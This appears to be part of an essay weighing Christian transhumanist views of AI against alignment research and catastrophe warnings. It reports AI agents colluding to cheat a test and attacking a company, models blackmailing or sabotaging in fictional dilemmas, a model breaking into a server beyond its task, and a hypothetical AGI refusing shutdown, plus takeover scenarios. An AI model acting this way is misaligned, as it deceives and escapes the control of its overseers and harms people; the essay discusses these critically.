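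### AI conduct and training in 2026

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how capable OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate, collaborated on cheating in a test, and in July 2026 attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Reasoning and communicating with one another did not make them behave well towards people, much as with the genes in the tiger. The episode counts against any simple version of Redding's claim in which more capable systems behave better by default. It can't refute Hart, who is talking about a will that knows the good for what it is.

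The best evidence for Redding's practical advice comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work with older models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, where they had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

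The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a very similar temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then produced new examples in which the AI also discussed its values and explained its choice. Training on these worked much better, lowering the rate to about 3%.

Training worked better still with examples in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these examples worked as well as some 85 million tokens of examples built to resemble the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on cases like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests, but it misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

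This supports Redding's view that giving an AI reasons works better than drilling it on particular cases, but not his premise that intelligence brings good values with it. Anthropic had already written down the values it wanted in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and the researchers had Claude rewrite the advice to fit that document. Without the rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%. The experiment also did not test anything as rich as a relationship of love and trust, since the researchers were changing a model's training text.

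One sample of reasoning in the study also bears on whether knowing the good is enough. A model noted that its plan "could be considered blackmail", and then put its assigned goal first. Hart's defenders could say that the model produced the right words without understanding them, and a transcript isn't enough to show whether they are right. Even after training on the constitution, models described Claude's beliefs differently from their own. They had apparently learned the description of a good character without fully applying it to themselves.

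Kutasov and colleagues ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models, and they say they do not fully understand why the methods work. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its scoring if other parts of its training reward that.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, was more pessimistic in December. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This assessment is compatible with the May results, which showed that some methods generalize better than others, but it makes it harder to believe that a model given good reasons will reliably act on them.

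Lindsey also reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is awkward for Redding's proposal, because he wants AI to take part in exchanges where ideas last by surviving criticism, and people can't criticise reasoning they never see. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, which might let them see some of that reasoning.

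## The association's hope and the warnings about AI

In 2026 the headline on the Christian Transhumanist Association's home page was "AI could remake the world—or end it", followed by a call to recover Christianity's bold vision for the future. The programme for that October's retreat promised a way to steer between "the AI apocalypses". The association sets out the proposals behind these slogans in *Super-Intelligence*, one of its web pages about particular technologies.

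### What the CTA proposes

The CTA asks Christians to press for AI that is transparent and accountable to the community, and for someone to measure its effects and publish the results. Many secular groups ask for the same. The CTA does not say who would measure the effects or what should happen if the results were bad.

Because AGI may become more powerful than people, the CTA wants developers to build into it Christian archetypes such as the Good Shepherd, the Suffering Servant, the Wise King and the heart of Mary. In C. G. Jung's psychology, an archetype is a figure that recurs in myths and dreams across cultures. The CTA believes that God revealed these figures and that they also evolved with humanity.

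To give an AI model the character of a shepherd, developers would probably write descriptions of the character and stories about it, train the model on them, and test whether its behaviour changed. Anthropic already does something like this with Claude's constitution, with some success. The proposal is therefore feasible, but Anthropic's researchers found that a model can learn to describe a good character without having one.

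Choosing between the archetypes would be harder. Suppose an AGI runs a hospital's intensive care unit, and the managers decide to switch it off because they no longer trust it. The AGI calculates that some patients will die as a result. The Suffering Servant, who in Isaiah goes quietly like a lamb to the slaughter, would accept the shutdown. The Good Shepherd might refuse, because he does not leave his flock when the wolf comes, and a king would expect the managers to obey him. The CTA also wants AGI to respect "individual sovereignty" and to answer to the community, which favours the Servant over the Shepherd, since sheep do not hold a shepherd to account. Developers would need a rule for ranking the archetypes, and an AGI's behaviour in a crisis would depend mostly on that rule.

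The CTA also speculates that an AGI might work out that it lives in a creation or a simulation, and that Jesus best represents the Creator. This idea is close to Redding's argument that intelligence tends toward the good. The CTA cites Romans 1:20, where Paul writes that people can know God from what he has made. But in the next verse Paul complains that people who knew God did not honour him, so the passage is poor support for expecting that an AGI would honour him.

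The CTA does not expect AGI for "a decade or more". It reasons that AGI must be able to observe, abstract and develop explanations, while language models only mimic human words. It adds that most human thought takes place below the level of language, as when someone throws a ball or falls in love.

This estimate looks badly out of date in late 2026. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which requires considerable abstraction. They may still fall short of AGI in the strict sense, which would include laying bricks, another of the CTA's examples. But a machine can do a person's work, or harm people, without thinking like a person. The CTA begins the same page by placing humanity "on the cusp" of machine intelligence beyond human abilities, which now seems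 more accurate than its estimate.

The CTA treats the years before AGI as time for managing the risks, so it matters when AGI arrives. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a warning with a much shorter timeline, according to Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*. He wrote that within a year a swarm of AI agents, more capable than the ones that attacked Hugging Face and about as badly aligned, could hypothetically take over the entire internet.

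Redding's own concerns are mostly about software that people already use. In an interview for the Beatrice Institute's *Can Christians Embrace Transhumanism on Their Own Terms?*, he said that software developers don't understand what they are building, and that social media algorithms control how people relate to one another. He wanted to decentralise social media so that the algorithms would be accountable to the people whose lives they affect. He also said that the way people use a tool now becomes the basis for later software, so he thinks Christians should get involved early.

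Decentralising is a plausible remedy for problems with social media feeds, since users who dislike one feed could move to another and see the difference. It is harder to see how users could hold a very capable AI to account if its own developers do not understand it.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning of catastrophe starts from the same ignorance that worries Redding. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the argument step by step.

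Companies grow AI models more than they engineer them. Training starts with billions of random numbers, and an automatic process repeatedly adjusts them until the model gives good answers. Nobody designs the resulting mechanism. Engineers can tell less about how a model will behave from these numbers than a biologist can tell about an animal from its DNA.

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that training an AI to behave a certain way does not make it want what its trainers want. Evolution favoured humans who found energy-rich food, which left them with a taste for sweetness. When people gained more control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Similarly, an AI rewarded for winning people's approval might come to want something else that only coincided with approval during training. Given more power, it might drug people to make them express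 happiness, or pursue a goal that has nothing to do with people.

The authors expect such an AI to be persistent. They describe a test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. One of the servers was down because the programmers had made a mistake. The model found an open port, started the server itself and completed the task.

None of this requires malice. People who clear forests generally have nothing against orangutans, but the orangutans lose their habitat anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would lose a conflict with a superintelligence just as surely, because it could copy itself, think faster than people and work around the clock. They don't claim to know how it would win. Similarly, anyone can predict that Stockfish, a strong chess program, will beat a human player without being able to predict its moves.

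The conclusion is conditional on a superintelligence being built "using anything remotely like current techniques", in the wording quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site.

The sucralose example shows that training can miss its target, but not that the miss will be fatal. Developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their results and try again, at least while their systems are weak. According to a review in Lawfare, the book does not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

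Readers argued about the last of these in the comments on *The Problem*, an essay in which MIRI makes a similar case. One commenter defended MIRI's view by imagining a city raising a dragon. Its keepers can learn a lot from the baby dragon, but once it is strong enough to burn the city, their lessons have to work the first time, whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up. A critic replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too, so a change of conditions need not matter. The critic also thought a few years with AIs of roughly human ability, before superintelligence, would make a takeover about three times less likely.

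The critic is right that the dragon story does not show that the keepers' lessons will fail. But a third of a very large risk is still large, and the city cannot try again if the lessons do fail.

Lincoln Cannon, a member of the CTA's board, accepts more of this than one might expect from a transhumanist. In *AI Apocalypse*, a response to statements Yudkowsky made two years before the book, Cannon (2023) generally agreed with him about the risk and thought he was "probably also right about the eventual destruction of humanity". He made one exception, for the case in which a superintelligence aligned with human values already exists. People would then have a real chance of avoiding extinction and becoming superintelligent themselves. For his reasoning, he refers readers to his New God Argument, a case for faith in God that is popular among religious transhumanists.

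Cannon's hope therefore depends heavily on a theological premise, and readers who reject that premise are left with something close to Yudkowsky's forecast. Even readers who accept it, and so conclude that a good superintelligence is possible, still need a reason to think that we will build one, or that the existing one will step in if we don't.

Cannon objects to "defeatist rhetoric". People are still alive and can still learn and work, and he sees no use in talking as if they couldn't. His objection is a fair response to Yudkowsky's remark in a 2023 interview that "we're all gonna die". It is less fair to the book, which ends with a case for hope. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Cold War and the damage to the ozone layer as dangers humanity dealt with, and MIRI has posted a draft treaty online to accompany the book.

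The disagreement is over whether a halt would work. Cannon expects secretive organisations, and some powerful ones that aren't secretive, to carry on regardless. Hardware is getting cheaper and software is improving, so he doubts some people's view that advanced AI costs too much to develop in secret.

Political support for slowing down has grown since he wrote. Evangelicals Now reported that by mid-September 2026 Amodei had called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea. In Britain, 70 MPs and peers wanted an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. Cannon could reply that endorsing a slowdown is easy, and that these people can't vouch for anyone working in secret.

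Most of the British Christians whom Evangelicals Now interviewed were calmer than Cannon. John Wyatt, a research scientist, said that talk of human extinction "seems overblown", although he expected AI agents to be capable of catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people. Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, was a little cynical about AI companies that had begun urging caution just as their share prices looked shaky. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, thought the problem was partly an old one, since people have used technology to seek security outside God since Babel.

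These are good reasons to worry about misuse and to distrust companies, but they don't answer Yudkowsky and Soares. Their argument doesn't depend on malicious users, and they were warning about AI long before there were AI share prices to protect. The American evangelical Russell Moore, who criticised the CTA in 2018, was more willing to listen to such warnings. In *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, Moore (2026) asked why no one cared that the companies' own leaders considered their systems almost beyond human control.

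### How fast, and under whose control?

Cannon admits he doesn't know in detail what people should do about the risk. He is persuaded only that the response should involve "increasing formal decentralization of power". He wrote this on his own website, and the CTA has not adopted his view.

His best reason is that an AI can be dangerous even when it is aligned. An AI that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned with him but dangerous to everyone else. If many people and organisations controlled powerful AI, no single owner could impose his will so easily. Cannon also discusses the transhumanist philosopher Max More, who expects many competing AIs with conflicting goals and so thinks people greatly exaggerate the threat from a single superintelligence.

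But giving more people control of AI also gives more people the chance to misuse it. Amodei's warnings include AI-assisted biological weapons, and one reckless owner might be enough to cause such a disaster. Competition between AIs may not protect people either. The commenter with the dragon also considered a city with a hundred dragons, each with an owner who believes it is loyal. The owners would still need what they learned from young dragons to be true of grown ones. David Watts, a biophysicist interviewed by Evangelicals Now, doubts that superintelligence is inevitable, but if it came he would expect rival factions of machines and some form of "mutually assured destruction".

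James Ledford fears the same kind of war as Cannon but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He was a founding member of the CTA but later resigned from its board. The association reported filling his seat in *CTA announces newest board member, Timothy Langer*. Ledford now writes on his own blog about what he calls Original Christian Transhumanism, and he does not speak for the CTA either.

In *A Rapid Acent to Superintelligence is Humanity's Safest Harbor*, Ledford (2026) compares the arrival of superintelligence to hot coals, which people cross as fast as they can. He argues that if AI advances slowly, states and companies will spend years using it for surveillance, war and commercial advantage, regulators will be too slow to stop them, and imperfect AIs will fight one another for supremacy. He prefers a rapid leap to one superintelligence, before the lesser systems can devastate the world.

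The danger Ledford describes is real, and if superintelligence were unavoidable, there would be some case for shortening the race. But his plan also depends on the winner being good. He says that any mind that improves itself far enough will discover that domination is "an epistemic defect", and that a superintelligence will have its own "come-to-Jesus moment". This is a much stronger form of Redding's argument, because Ledford says the change must happen. It faces the same objections, but more is at stake because his plan leaves no rival system to restrain the winner if he is wrong.

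Ledford also expects the lesser AIs to be misaligned. So at some point between them and superintelligence, more intelligence has to start making an AI better aligned, and he gives no way of telling where that point is. Elsewhere in the post he writes of a "benevolently aligned" leap engineered by people. If engineers must align the AI, they will need time, and his plan gives them as little as possible.

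The CTA's call for AI that answers to the community is closer to Cannon's position. Cannon's approach would also leave more room to correct a mistake, at least until an AI became too powerful to restrain.

### Are human limits something to overcome?

Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical, or formal letter of teaching, on May 25, 2026, and Ledford published his post the next day. The encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about how to protect the human person in an age of AI. Joseph Meaney, a Catholic bioethicist, discusses it in the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*.

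Leo does not reject AI but wants to "disarm" it, by which he means preventing it from dominating humanity, freeing it from monopolies and opening it to public debate. Redding could agree with all of this. For Leo, the Tower of Babel represents the worship of profit and the reduction of people to data. He contrasts it with Nehemiah's rebuilding of the walls of Jerusalem, in which people with different gifts worked together.

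He describes AI as data processing that imitates the human intellect but has no body, emotions, conscience or spiritual capacity. The political writer Yuval Levin thought this definition was too narrow and dismissive to account for how much AI could change the world, according to an essay for the Social Science Research Council. The same criticism applies to the CTA's remark that language models only mimic human words.

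Leo's strongest argument against transhumanism concerns the weak. He warns that people who treat the human condition as an obstacle may start to think that some lives are worth less than others. They may then justify "necessary sacrifices" by the most vulnerable to improve the species. Leo still believes that God calls people to go beyond themselves, but through love and without contempt for their limits. According to a summary on Ledford's blog, Leo holds that people become more than human by divine grace, and that brain implants or genetic modification cannot achieve this. Meaney adds that God's Son saved people by taking on their weakness.

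Ledford replied by asking what the Catholic belief in transfiguration and a new body was about, if nothing may surpass humanity. But that belief doesn't require Catholics to expect new bodies from technology, because they believe God will provide them.

The CTA's Substack published a friendlier response, *On the Magnificence of Humanity*. It appears to be by Dustin Ashley, a board member with a Master of Divinity, since a reader's comment thanks "Dustin" for it. Ashley agrees with Leo on most points. He calls the development of AI "increasingly reckless" and worries that it could destroy livelihoods, erode culture and escape human control. He also accepts that the extremes of transhumanism may dehumanise people, and he asks for each idea to be examined in good faith.

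Ashley disagrees with Leo about Christian humanism, the tradition that Leo wants to revive. Ashley describes it as a Renaissance philosophy that may lack the intellectual tools for a digital age. He says Christian transhumanism has those tools because it can draw on both Christian humanism and secular transhumanism, but he doesn't name any of them.

In *On the Pursuit of Faith and Reason*, another article for the newsletter, Ashley thinks Christians can adopt transhumanism and reshape it to fit their teaching, as early theologians such as Clement of Alexandria did with Greek philosophy. To complete the comparison, he would need to show what transhumanists know that Leo does not. He could point to their work on superintelligence. Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association, and Yudkowsky also came out of the transhumanist movement, so some of the most serious warnings about AI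 began there. Citing this work would also be a good way to address the gap that Levin sees in the encyclical.

Ashley and Leo have nearly the same view of the purpose of human life. Ashley hopes for humanity "truly becoming more than human" through its fulfilment in faith, hope and love. The reader who thanked Ashley asked why he didn't write "more fully human" instead, since "more than human" might suggest that God's creation of humans was not enough.

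They would also agree about healing the sick. Many of the limits that people once had to accept were terrible. For most of history, about half of all children died before adulthood, and no one now thinks parents should have gone on accepting that. It is equally hard to object on Leo's grounds to the brain implant that lets Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed, control a computer.

The CTA expects that brain implants could one day join human minds to AI and produce a hybrid superintelligence. Because people tend to fight and to seek power, it wants "extraordinarily high ethical and human rights standards" for anyone allowed to connect. Such standards might keep out some dangerous people, but they would also divide humanity into a few who may connect and everyone else, who would have to rely on the good character of those few. Ashley takes from the encyclical the question of what these technologies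 will do for "the least among us". That question gives Christians a reason to welcome Arbaugh's implant and to hesitate over the hybrid superintelligence, while the Affirmation's support for growth in every part of human life could apply to both.
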